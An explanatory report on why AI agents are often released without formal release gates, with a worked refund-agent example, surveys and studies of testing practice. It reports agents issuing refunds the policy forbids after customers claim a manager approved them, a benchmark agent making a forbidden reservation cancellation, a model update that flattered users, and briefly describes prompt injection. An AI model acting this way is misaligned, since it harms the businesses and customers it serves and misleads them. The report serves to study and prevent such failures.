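# Why AI agents are released without formal release gates

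## What a release gate for an AI agent is

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out several steps toward a goal, using tools that can change things outside the conversation. A program that reads a complaint, looks up the order and sends the money back is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains a shop's refund policy is not. A release gate is a check before release that has written criteria, required evidence, a named decision-maker who can block the release, and a record of the decision. Many agents appear to go into use without one.

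The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, lists the components of an agent: a model, standing instructions (the system prompt), tools for acting on other systems, and often a memory. Two further properties determine how much harm an agent can do. Its action-space is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, and its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach its goal. Anyone with access to the agent's settings can change both without changing the model.

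Several organisations are usually involved in a single agent. The model provider trains and supplies the language model. An agent builder, or a company that sells a platform for building agents, adds the instructions, the tools and the program that connects them. The deployer puts the agent into use, whether it built the agent or configured someone else's. One company can hold all these roles, as IMDA points out, but they are often separate, and each company then makes its own release. A model provider may have tested its model carefully without knowing a particular retailer's refund rules.

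### The four parts

Engineers used gates before language models existed. NASA (2013) described the "key decision points" in its projects as gates and assigned each one a Decision Authority, the official responsible for approving the move to the next phase.

A fuller example is the signed "authorization to operate" that CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, requires for every information system in production. The team that owns the system assembles the evidence: a security and privacy plan, a report on the weaknesses that assessors found, a schedule for fixing them, a privacy assessment, and a contingency plan that staff have rehearsed. Only the agency's chief information officer can grant or deny the authorization, after weighing the remaining risk against federal requirements and the agency's own risk tolerance. The agency records the decision and the remaining deficiencies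 in a central register.

The criteria in this process leave room for judgement, so a gate does not have to be a set of numerical thresholds. The chief information officer may also approve a system with known faults. A pass therefore means that an identifiable person accepted the remaining risk on stated grounds, not that the system is free of defects.

*Agent Evaluation Series* (Sinha, Yildirim and Singh, 2026), a talk for users of Microsoft's Dynamics 365 business software, applies the same structure to agents. Its example is an agent that turns emailed orders into entries in a sales system. More than 500 adversarial test cases reveal two critical faults, personal data in the error logs and invented product codes, and the agent stays blocked until the team fixes them. The example also shows that a gate can miss faults, because the approved agent later creates an order for the wrong customer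 after confusing two companies with similar names.

Software can make some release decisions, but someone still has to choose the pass rates it uses. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes software that approves agents with high pass rates, blocks those with low ones, and refers those in between to a person.

### A refund agent, held and then released

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. The retailer is the deployer, and a software company built the agent using a third firm's language model. Before testing starts, the retailer writes down three criteria and collects 800 past and invented requests. Experienced staff agree on the correct outcome for each request, and these answers are the ground truth against which anyone can score the agent's work.

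| Criterion | Required | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success: correct outcome on ordinary requests | at least 380 of 400 | 388 | 386 |
| Forbidden payments: refunds that the policy rules out | 0 in 300 attempts | 2 | 0 |
| Escalation: passing a case to staff where the policy requires it | at least 98 of 100 | 99 | 99 |

The tone of the agent's messages has no agreed right answer, so the retailer assesses it with an LLM judge, a language model that grades the work of another model or agent. The retailer uses these grades only as information, and they cannot hold up the release.

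The head of payments makes the decision. She does not report to the team that wants the launch, and the agent gets no access to the live payment system until she approves. She holds the first version because the agent paid refunds in two of the 300 cases where the policy forbids them. In both cases, the customer had written that a store manager had already agreed to the refund. The agent handled 98% of all 800 requests correctly, so a single average would have hidden the most important failure. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) addresses this problem with a published readiness score that includes rules for blocking release regardless of the average.

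The head of payments records the date, the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools, the agent's permissions, the three results and the transcripts of the two bad payments. She also writes down what she needs to see before she will review the agent again. The builder changes the payment tool so that it rejects any order the sales system marks as ineligible. The team then reruns all 800 requests, because a fix in one place can affect behaviour in another. This time the agent passes, so she approves it and adds a second entry to the record.

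Even if the test requests resemble the real ones, zero bad payments in 300 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1%. If 10,000 customers a year ask for refunds that the policy forbids, that could mean 100 wrong payments. The head of payments may reasonably accept this risk, perhaps because the sums are small, but she should put the reason in the record.

If any of the four parts is missing, the retailer has something weaker than a release gate. Her approval is a formality if there is no evidence behind it, and without a record nobody can establish six months later which version passed or whether she knowingly accepted the 1%.

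The loss of written criteria is harder to notice, because the meeting still takes place and people still look at results. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, no test in the deployment process measured sycophancy, the other measurements looked good, and a small trial group liked the update. The company launched it and began to withdraw it within days. The testers had no criterion to judge their concern against, and this gap would be the same for an agent as it was for this chat model.

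Written guidance most easily leaves out the authority to block a release. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) offers organisations a checklist that covers acceptance criteria, a full test in a copy of the live environment, human oversight and a way to roll back. The checklist is sensible, but it names no one who can refuse a release, so a team could answer every question badly and launch anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to assigning that authority. It recommends clear criteria for release, update and retraction, and a division of labour in which developers build the tests, deployers set criteria that suit their own use, and outside evaluators verify the results. It also cites the call by NIST, the US standards institute, for explicit go/no-go approval,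 but its division of labour does not settle who gives that approval.

### Practices that resemble a gate

An evaluation is any measurement of how an agent behaves. It becomes part of a gate only if a release depends on the result, so the same test can be part of a gate at one company and not at another. Sinha and colleagues put the rule as "if it doesn't block, it doesn't count". At OpenAI, tests for direct harm by malicious users could block a launch, while tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress. After the sycophancy episode, the company promised to treat the second group as blocking too.

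A runtime control is a limit or check that applies while the agent is running, such as a permission, a request for approval, or a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from spreading. The retailer's modified payment tool is a runtime control because it stops a payment, whereas the gate stops a version of the agent from being released. The gate can require the control, because the head of payments may refuse any version that lacks it.

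Human review means that a person checks an agent's output or approves its action, before or after release. If staff at the retailer approve every refund above £200, they are judging refunds one at a time, and it may be nobody's job to ask whether the agent should be running. Human review before launch can still provide evidence for a release gate.

A staged rollout is the hardest practice to distinguish from a release gate. The team releases an agent to a small group first, then widens or reverses the release according to what it observes. Google Cloud recommends moving from a sandbox to a "canary", a small slice of live use, and then to full production. Each widening is a gate if someone has written down the conditions for it and can refuse it, but not if the team goes ahead because a week has passed without complaints. Shadow mode, in which the agent processes real requests but takes no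 real action, gives the team evidence, but the team still has to decide whether to release the agent.

A system card is a document, usually published at launch, that tells outsiders how a developer tested the safety of a model or product. Publishing one doesn't require a release gate or prove that one exists, and a company can also gate a release without publishing anything. OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", so smaller updates went through its internal review without a system card.

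### What counts as a release

The first launch of an agent counts as a release. A new model version, prompt or tool, or a wider permission, should also count, since any of these can change what the agent does.

Even small changes to an agent can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. After users complained about quality, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to isolate the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. In March it had also lowered the default amount of reasoning the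 agent does before answering, and it reversed that after about a month. Neither change altered the model itself. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad suite of evaluations for every change to that system prompt.

Some changes happen without a decision by the deployer. A model provider may update the model, or the documents that an agent consults may go out of date. IMDA gives the example of PwC Singapore, where the team that built a report-drafting agent watches for model changes and puts updates through a standard procedure instead of leaving them to users. Sinha and colleagues include new user groups among the events that should trigger a fresh evaluation, though the software may be unchanged. An agent that stores lessons from its past work also alters its own later behaviour. Huo and colleagues ask who audits such changes, but leave the question open.

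Owners of ordinary software also have to decide which of its constant changes need a full review. CMS usually grants authorizations for three years and requires a new one after a major change, such as a software upgrade or a change in the information the system collects. This works tolerably well when engineers can tell which functions a change affects and the same input gives the same output. Neither condition holds reliably for agents. The same request can produce different actions on different runs, so passing a test once is weak evidence that an agent will pass it again. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a change to a prompt, model or interface can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. In Claude Code, a two-sentence edit to a prompt hurt the quality of the work, though such an edit would not obviously count as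 a major change on the CMS list.

It can even be hard to say when an agent is released. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated a research system whose agents might be halfway through a long task when new software arrived. The company ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually shifted traffic from the old to the new.

A deployer therefore has to decide which changes count as a release. If every edit counts, the full gate may run several times a day and people will look for ways around it. If only major changes count, something like the Claude Code instruction goes through unexamined. A reasonable compromise is to list in advance which changes need the full gate and which need a shorter set of tests, and to name someone who decides the doubtful cases. There may also be no single answer to whether a company has a release gate, since it could gate new models strictly but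 let any engineer rewrite the prompt.

Four explanations could account for agents being released without a gate. The first, immaturity, is that methods for testing agents are not yet good enough to support criteria that anyone would want to enforce. The second, hidden controls, is that large firms have gates that outsiders cannot see. The third, low priority, is that gating ranks below other work or that nobody owns it. The fourth, substitution, is that runtime controls, human review and staged rollouts already serve the gate's purpose. All four can be true at once, even within one company. A bank might keep a strict, unpublished gate for its payments agent, rely on permissions and staff approval for its customer-service agent, and have no controls for an office assistant that no department owns and no one knows how to test.

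## How much evidence there is that gates are missing

The complaint that companies release agents without gates can mean three things: a company has no gate, it checks its agents without written criteria, or it runs a complete gate but publishes nothing about it. Published material is the easiest evidence to collect, so people often treat findings about what companies publish as findings about what they do.

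The retailer in the refund example has a complete gate, but an outsider searching its website would find no sign of it. At another company, a lead engineer might try the same twenty requests before every launch and refuse to ship if one fails. Her check works, but it is unwritten and ends when she changes jobs. It isn't a release gate, because a gate includes written criteria, but her team does check its agents before release. At a third company, managers might publish a release policy that their staff ignore.

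The more often companies with release gates publish something about them, the more strongly a company's silence suggests that it has no gate. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies have a gate, that ten of those 50 publish something about it, and that companies without a gate publish nothing. Of the 90 silent companies, 40 (44%) have a gate. That is close to the 50% an outsider would have assumed before searching, so silence is weak evidence. If 45 of the 50 published something, only five of the 55 silent companies (9%) would have a gate, and silence would be strong evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies that have gates for AI agents publish something about them.

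### What developers publish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the public could learn about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. From 95 candidates, they kept general-purpose agents that anyone can use without programming, that can work through several steps with little supervision, and that either attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields per agent, 1,350 in all, including the underlying model, the ways a user can stop the agent, and the safety tests that the developer reports. They worked from documentation, websites, demos and papers, and ran no tests of their own.

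The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something does not exist. When they say that a developer discloses nothing, they mean "None found", though a reader could easily take it to mean "None".

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results. For 23 agents, the researchers found no information about third-party testing. Only four agents have their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A developer may publish a card for the underlying model, but it doesn't necessarily cover the tools and permissions that the agent adds.

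Information was missing for 17% of all the fields Staufer and colleagues checked, but for 56% of those on safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240). The safety-related share was 44% for chat products and 66% for enterprise platforms, which often leave safety choices to the customer. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only the same four come with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the team's summary on the AI Agent Index website. This counts against the idea that the gaps exist because developers of less autonomous agents have less to report.

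The researchers gave the companies four weeks before publication to correct their entries, which was a chance to mention any unpublished gate. Only 23% replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. The rest may have had nothing to add, or they may not have wanted to discuss internal procedures with academics by email. Staufer and colleagues warn that they may have missed internal evaluations and risk management because they relied on public information.

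One of their case studies shows how little a company may publish about a test of its product. HubSpot, a business software company, says that an outside firm carried out penetration testing on Breeze, its platform for building agents. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a product. HubSpot gives no method or results, so readers can't tell what the test covered or whether a bad result could have delayed a release.

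Full disclosure doesn't prove that an agent has a release gate either. Claude Code was the only agent for which the researchers found information in all eight safety fields, yet Anthropic shipped the prompt instruction that it soon had to withdraw. That fault concerned quality, however, not safety.

The Index therefore supports the claim that most developers of leading general-purpose agents publish no safety results for them. It offers no direct evidence about what the companies write down or do internally. It also leaves out agents that companies build for their own staff and agents built for one field, such as law. A retailer's refund agent would not qualify, nor would most agents that deployers configure for a single task.

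### What teams tell researchers in confidence

Interviews can reveal practices that companies never publish. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) promised confidentiality to people who built agents and asked them how they worked. The interviews, held between April and November 2025, covered 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots with real users. The researchers also collected 306 survey responses and narrowed these to 86 systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so many results rest on far fewer than 86 answers.

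Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams (75%) evaluated their agents without a benchmark, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One started from scratch with answers labelled by experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

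The survey result people are most likely to repeat, that 74% of deployed agents depend on human evaluation, comes from only 31 people, who could each choose several methods. About 23 of them chose human review, 16 an LLM judge and 13 rule-based checks. Pan and colleagues describe the agents as relying "primarily" on human evaluation, but the question measured how many teams use each method, not how heavily they rely on it. Even if the 31 were a random sample, which they were not, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 86%.

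Some of the 75% that have no benchmark may still have a gate, because a gate needs evidence and a benchmark is only one form of it. Instead of collecting 800 test requests, the retailer could have run the agent in shadow mode for two weeks and asked two experienced employees to read every refund it proposed. If the head of payments had written down beforehand how many bad refunds she would tolerate, and could refuse to go live, the retailer would have had a gate without a benchmark.

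An A/B test, like a staged rollout, can also supply the evidence. Some customers use the new version before anyone decides whether it should replace the old one, so the gate controls only the wider release.

The 74% figure is also ambiguous, because the survey counted two kinds of checking as human review. In the interviews, Pan and colleagues found that during development, experts judged whether an agent's answers were right, and their judgements could have served as evidence for a release. In production, people approved individual actions, as when engineers decided whether to carry out the repairs that an agent recommended. None of the study's 13 findings is about who could have refused to release the agent.

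One interviewed team used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent by hand for each client in response to feedback. A team could work this way with or without a release gate. The client may be operating a gate if it has to accept the agent in writing before it goes live, but there is probably no gate if the team keeps adjusting an agent that is already live.

Another limitation of the sample, which the Index shares, is that it covers only agents that had reached users. It leaves out any agent that was permanently blocked, and also the gate that blocked it, unless the same company released something else. Researchers are therefore most likely to overlook a strict gate where it blocks agents most often.

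Pan and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and they say their results show the leading edge. Such teams probably test more than the average deployer, so benchmarks could be even rarer elsewhere. This is a guess, though, and the last interviews are now a year old.

### What open-source projects contain

Open-source developers usually publish their tests with their code. For the reason given in the example of the 100 companies, finding no tests in an open-source project is therefore better evidence that none exist than finding none on a company's website.

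*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 agent projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. As of May 2026, each had at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The reviewers read each project's code, settings, documentation and tests, and recorded what kinds of test they found. A project can count in more than one row below.

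| Kind of test | Projects, out of 157 | What one project checks |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) | That the program cleans up old sandboxes correctly |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) | That a browser agent cannot open forbidden websites |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and tests resembling red-teaming | 78 (49.7%) | That the agent chooses the expected tools for a task |
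| Prompt-injection, jailbreak and other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) | That an instruction file cannot smuggle in a forbidden file path |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it will read, such as a web page. Among the projects that the reviewers judged open to prompt injection, 97.8% had no test for it.

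Most of these developers can therefore check that their software runs properly, but only about half have a visible way of checking what the agent chooses to do. The other half's repositories contain little that anyone could use to judge the agent's behaviour, so a maintainer who blocks a release there will usually do so because of an ordinary bug.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The last two rows of the table overlap in meaning, since both cover adversarial tests, and the reviewers did not calculate how often two people would classify the same project the same way. They used language models to help find candidate files, then checked those files by hand. Even so, a practice measured at 5.1% could be common only if the reviewers had made a great many errors.

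Dai and colleagues point out that a repository may also leave out hosted services, the model provider's own controls, and the settings a particular deployer chooses. OpenAI's Codex appears both in their sample and in the AI Agent Index, where it is one of the four agents with a system card. Someone who judged Codex by its repository alone would not see that card.

The presence of a test also doesn't show that anything depends on its result. On GitHub, the rule that blocks a change when a test fails is a project setting, which isn't included in the code a reviewer downloads.

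Open-source projects are closer to having gates than the table suggests, because their normal way of working provides two of the four parts, a decision-maker and a record. Maintainers can usually refuse a proposed change, and the project's history records what they accepted and when. Written criteria for the agent's behaviour, and evidence that it meets them, are harder to find. When maintainers publish a new version, they are releasing code, and a bank that adopts it decides separately whether to put the agent in front of customers. The bank may have a strict gate of its own that the repository doesn't show.

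### What companies report in surveys

Industry surveys come closer to measuring whether organisations have written criteria, but their sponsors usually sell products that address the problems the surveys report. Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI systems, surveyed 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees (Sekuj, 2026, *New Monte Carlo Research*). Of the engineers and architects who build agents, 46% said their organisation had documented, aligned criteria for when an agent is ready for real use, compared with 58% of leaders.

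If the two groups work at similar companies, some leaders believe in criteria that their engineers have never seen or do not accept. It is hard to tell which, because the question combined "documented" and "aligned". A builder whose company has a written standard that two departments dispute could honestly answer no, so the 46% may understate how many companies have written criteria. A yes also does not mean that anyone can hold back an agent that misses the standard. In the same survey, 64% of respondents said that their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt prepared to support, which suggests that at some companies the criteria do not delay releases much.

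Other surveys contain evidence that many companies do test before release, although the tests can miss problems. According to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half of 157 enterprises had, within a year, deployed an agent or another feature based on a language model that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer. A quarter had done so more than once. At least half of the sample therefore tested at least one agent or feature before releasing it.

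Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a later VentureBeat survey of 140 respondents, conducted in August. In that survey, 61% reported such a failure, but this figure covers only organisations that run evaluations before deployment. The earlier 50% covered the whole sample, so the difference does not show that failures became more common. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so neither figure describes companies in general.

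These failures don't show whether any release depended on the evaluation. VentureBeat addressed this more directly by asking whether automated evaluation results alone can authorise a change in production. In August, 32% of respondents at organisations that deploy autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future. Each arrangement contains part of a gate if the evaluation or the approver can also stop the change.

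The published accounts describe the question in two ways. VentureBeat's earlier report refers to deploying changes to agents, while Plumb describes agents deploying code or system changes themselves. Approving a new version of an agent is a release decision, but approving a change the agent makes to another system is only human review of its work.

### Who has asked about gates directly

Harness, which sells software for building, testing and releasing other software, asked the most direct question. For Harness's report *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (DLC means development lifecycle), the firm Sapio Research surveyed 700 technology professionals in July 2026. All worked at organisations with more than $100 million in annual revenue, at least 1,000 employees, at least 100 developers, and agents in at least a live proof of concept.

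Harness asked how these organisations decide whether a change to an agent may go into production. Among those that make such changes, 58% said they check every change against the same standard. About half of these use an automated scorecard, and the others have a person apply a checklist. Another 31% use criteria that vary by reviewer or change, and 11% have no formal process.

The report also gives a much lower figure, 19%, for respondents whose gate automatically blocks every bad release without exception. This is too strict a test of whether a company has a gate. The US agency CMS and the retailer would both fail it, because a person makes the decision at each.

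The 58% is a better starting point, but it measures only one of the four parts of a release gate. A company may have a fixed standard but nobody who can enforce it and no record of the result. The remaining 42% report having no written criteria that apply from one change to the next, so they lack a full release gate, though most still review changes in some way. The 11% with no formal process is the nearest thing to an estimate of companies with no gate at all, and even some of those may have an engineer who tests changes with twenty favourite requests.

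Another answer in the same survey casts doubt on the 58%. Harness asked what share of agent-related changes goes through a standard pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and deploy software. The average was 53%, and only 7% of organisations sent nearly all such changes through one. Many companies may apply their fixed standard outside the pipeline, but it is at least as likely that respondents who said "every change" were thinking of major launches and forgot about prompt edits.

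In both vendors' surveys, about half of the respondents at large companies say that a written or fixed standard exists. Both sponsors profit from alarming results, so the true share may be higher. But people also tend to think well of their own controls, which could mean the true share is lower. In the Harness survey, 74% were confident that their tests would catch a serious failure, yet around 80% of those had no gate that blocks every bad release. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger. Neither survey covers small companies, where a written standard may be less common.

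No independent study appears to have covered all four parts of a release gate. Researchers have counted published safety results, benchmarks and test files, and vendors have asked about standards and automatic blocking. The most revealing question would be when someone last refused to release an agent and why, because a company whose gate exists only on paper would struggle to answer.

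## The view that testing methods are not ready

Some companies may release agents without a gate because they don't know how to build one they could defend. The retailer's refund agent was easier to test than most, since staff agreed on the right outcome of each request and anyone can recognise a forbidden payment. An agent that drafts market reports is harder to test because experts may disagree about which drafts are good, the agent may write a different one each time, and the builder may not learn from a low score what to change. A manager who delayed the launch on such evidence would soon have to explain to colleagues why the pass mark was 80% and not 75%, so she might reasonably prefer not to set one.

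Developers' reports give this view some support. Reliability was the top development challenge for the teams that Pan and colleagues studied. Half of the enterprises in VentureBeat's first survey had released something that passed their tests and then failed a customer.

### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues report interviews with 19 people who build agents and other products on language models. Thirteen had trouble deciding what to measure or what score would be good enough. At one company, designers, product managers and engineers discovered that they meant different things by "quality". They settled on measuring "groundedness", whether an answer is based on the customer's own documents, because people objected to it least.

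Evaluators can disagree about whether an agent followed a written policy even when they can consult it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people judge 120 conversations between simulated customers and airline or retail agents. Both had the company's policy, but they agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in only 65% of cases. After they met to align their criteria, they agreed in 74%.

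A shortage of methods is only part of the problem. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public services, argues that an institution must state which outcomes it counts as failures before anyone can test for them. If a city council hasn't decided whether its agent may leave a form half finished, testers can't know whether to count a half-finished form as a failure.

### How many runs a gate needs

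Even when the correct answers are agreed, a single test run can give a misleading score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and settings on 500 programming tasks, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. With nothing changed between runs, the best and worst scores of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model picks its words least randomly. One agent solved an average of 34% of the tasks per run but solved only 15.5% of them five times out of five.

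Statistical methods can deal with this, but they require many runs. If an agent fails at a true rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs enough failure-free runs to bring that chance down to 5%, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed if exactly one fails.

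| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The retailer's figure of about 1% matches the second row. For an agent that can wipe a database, 1% is far too high, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes ten times as many runs.

Detecting that a new version is slightly worse takes even more work. The usual formula for the number of runs per version, which Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies to agents, is roughly

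n = 2m(1 − m)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where m is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 85%, m is 0.875 and d is 0.05, so each version needs about 690 runs. A fall to 80% takes only about 200 runs per version, but a fall to 88% takes about 3,800. Running both versions on the same requests can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between requests then affect both versions alike.

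All these figures assume that the runs are independent and that the test requests resemble the real ones. Suppose the retailer had run each of 30 requests ten times. Runs of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.5, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5), which is too few even to rule out a 5% failure rate.

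How closely a test resembles real use is harder to put into a formula. *Read and Ignore* warns that an agent that behaves well in a test scenario full of documents may behave differently when the records are nearly empty, as they sometimes are in live use. Running the first scenario another thousand times would not reveal that difference.

### What the runs cost

Bhardwaj estimates that testing one new version of an agent could cost $25,000 to $75,000. He assumes 50 scenarios, 100 runs of each, and $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent on a leading model. That many runs would let a company judge each scenario separately. If it only needed to detect a fall in overall success from 90% to 85%, it could run the new version 690 times, for about $3,500 to $10,000 at the same prices, as long as it had kept comparable results for the old version.

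Simple agents cost far less to test. Bhardwaj's own experiments with shopping, support and coding agents took 7,605 runs and cost $227, about three cents a run. Im spent about four cents on each customer-service conversation. At those prices, the retailer could repeat its 800-request test for less than $40, so computing costs can hardly explain why a company has no gate for that kind of agent.

People are the larger expense. If an expert needs ten minutes to check one result, 690 results take 115 hours. The practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said specialists were expensive to recruit, and one said colleagues found the work boring. The expense also recurs, because new product features need new test cases.

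Testers can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Bhardwaj reports that this method, sequential testing, cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. He also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to the usual pass and fail. The third verdict suits agents well, but a company then has to decide whether to launch an agent when its result is inconclusive.

### When the model changes

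A test result applies only to the version tested. Bhardwaj gives the example, with illustrative figures, of an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right team on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the model provider has updated the model without notice. Companies that have to reproduce old results know this problem. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports that at one of the 12 companies studied, continued access to earlier model versions depended on contracts with outside vendors. The company could also run models on its own machines, where nobody else would change them, but those models were less capable than the large hosted ones.

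Developers can avoid much of this problem by using a fixed model version for as long as the provider offers it. When the provider withdraws that version, they still have to repeat the tests, by a deadline the provider sets.

### Scores that do not show what to fix

Seventeen of the 19 people interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues had collected test results that they could not turn into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. Sometimes the feedback was too general. When a tester found one team's chatbot patronising, the team did not know whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the answers. In other cases the score was precise but nobody could trace its cause, because the prompt, the model, its settings and the document search all affect the result. One designer said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is of little use to someone who doesn't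 know what produced it.

The head of payments could hold the refund agent at a gate before anyone had diagnosed the problem or knew how to fix it. But if nobody can say what would let a blocked agent pass, the block may last for months, and managers will be tempted to overrule it. One interviewee said that when evaluators find a problem late and have no solution to offer, the team releases the product and promises to deal with the problem later.

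Another interviewee had asked colleagues whether they would withdraw their product if its groundedness score was bad. "No one answers," she said. They may not answer because the score is hard to interpret. But her team had a measure and could have chosen at least a rough threshold, so her account fits the low-priority explanation at least as well.

Van der Maden and colleagues interpret the interviews differently, arguing that informal manual testing is a necessary adaptation. Twelve of the 19 participants began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. Earlier researchers had expected teams to abandon such testing once better metrics arrived. But a general-purpose model has no test set made for the particular job, users legitimately disagree about quality, and familiar metrics often don't match users' experience. An experienced person can also notice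 faults that no metric covers.

This argument is a good reason to use human judgement, but a weaker reason to have no written criteria. One participant, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompts for different characters, read the results aloud and gave each a mark out of ten in a large spreadsheet. She called it "based on vibes". Her spreadsheet would be most of a release gate if it had a minimum mark and someone had the authority to enforce it. Teams could also allow for unexpected problems by letting any of three named experts hold a release if they give a written reason.

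The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the tools have improved since then. The study also recruited participants largely through professional networks, so it may have missed teams that had given up on evaluation.

### Companies that held agents back

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues spoke to 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents that help develop software. They use "qualification absence" to mean the lack of any scalable, automatic way to establish that an agent's output is fit for its purpose. Tests can show that code runs, but often not that it does what the designer intended or complies with a regulation that affects several parts of a product.

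People still verified the output at all four companies that gave agents bounded tasks of their own, and one company working under safety rules required two reviewers for code. The practitioners trusted this human review but worried that it could not keep up, since agents produce work faster than people can read it. Two participants said that for complex or niche tasks they could write the code themselves faster than they could check and debug the tool's code.

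Four of the 12 companies let agents do things in experiments that the companies did not allow in daily work. One company in a safety-regulated industry had built a group of agents that assessed the risks of malfunctions and produced a table of requirements. It kept the system experimental because safety work requires documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and nobody could supply them for a system whose output varies.

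This case does not fit well with the view that immature testing methods explain the lack of gates, because the company had no way to test the system and so did not use it. Poor methods lead to a release without a gate only where people treat missing evidence as permission to go ahead, and that needs a separate explanation. They might do so because of competition, or because they believe mistakes will be easy to reverse. The 12 companies are a small sample, seven of them large, and their agents worked on software, not with customers, so other companies may well have chosen differently.

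### What LLM judges miss

An LLM judge is the obvious substitute when experts are too expensive. Im tested how well such a judge works on tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and can change the company's database. He ran 90 airline and retail tasks three times each with two agent models and four arrangements of safety checks, which gave 2,160 conversations. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct version. Im gave the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, only the customer's situation and a transcript that included the agent's actions, as in live use, where there is no answer key.

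The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice about the same episode, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of episodes. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. A company that checked only whether its judge was consistent would have missed this problem.

The most serious errors were forbidden changes to the database. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. Human labellers found 11 such changes in the 120 episodes, and 55 episodes in which the agent did everything correctly. Im then had several judges read the full transcripts of all 120.

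| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct episodes failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule, no model | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the better judge, but when given the policy it also rejected most of the good work. A release gate that used it with the policy might never approve any agent, while a gate that used the weaker judge would let a dangerous agent through.

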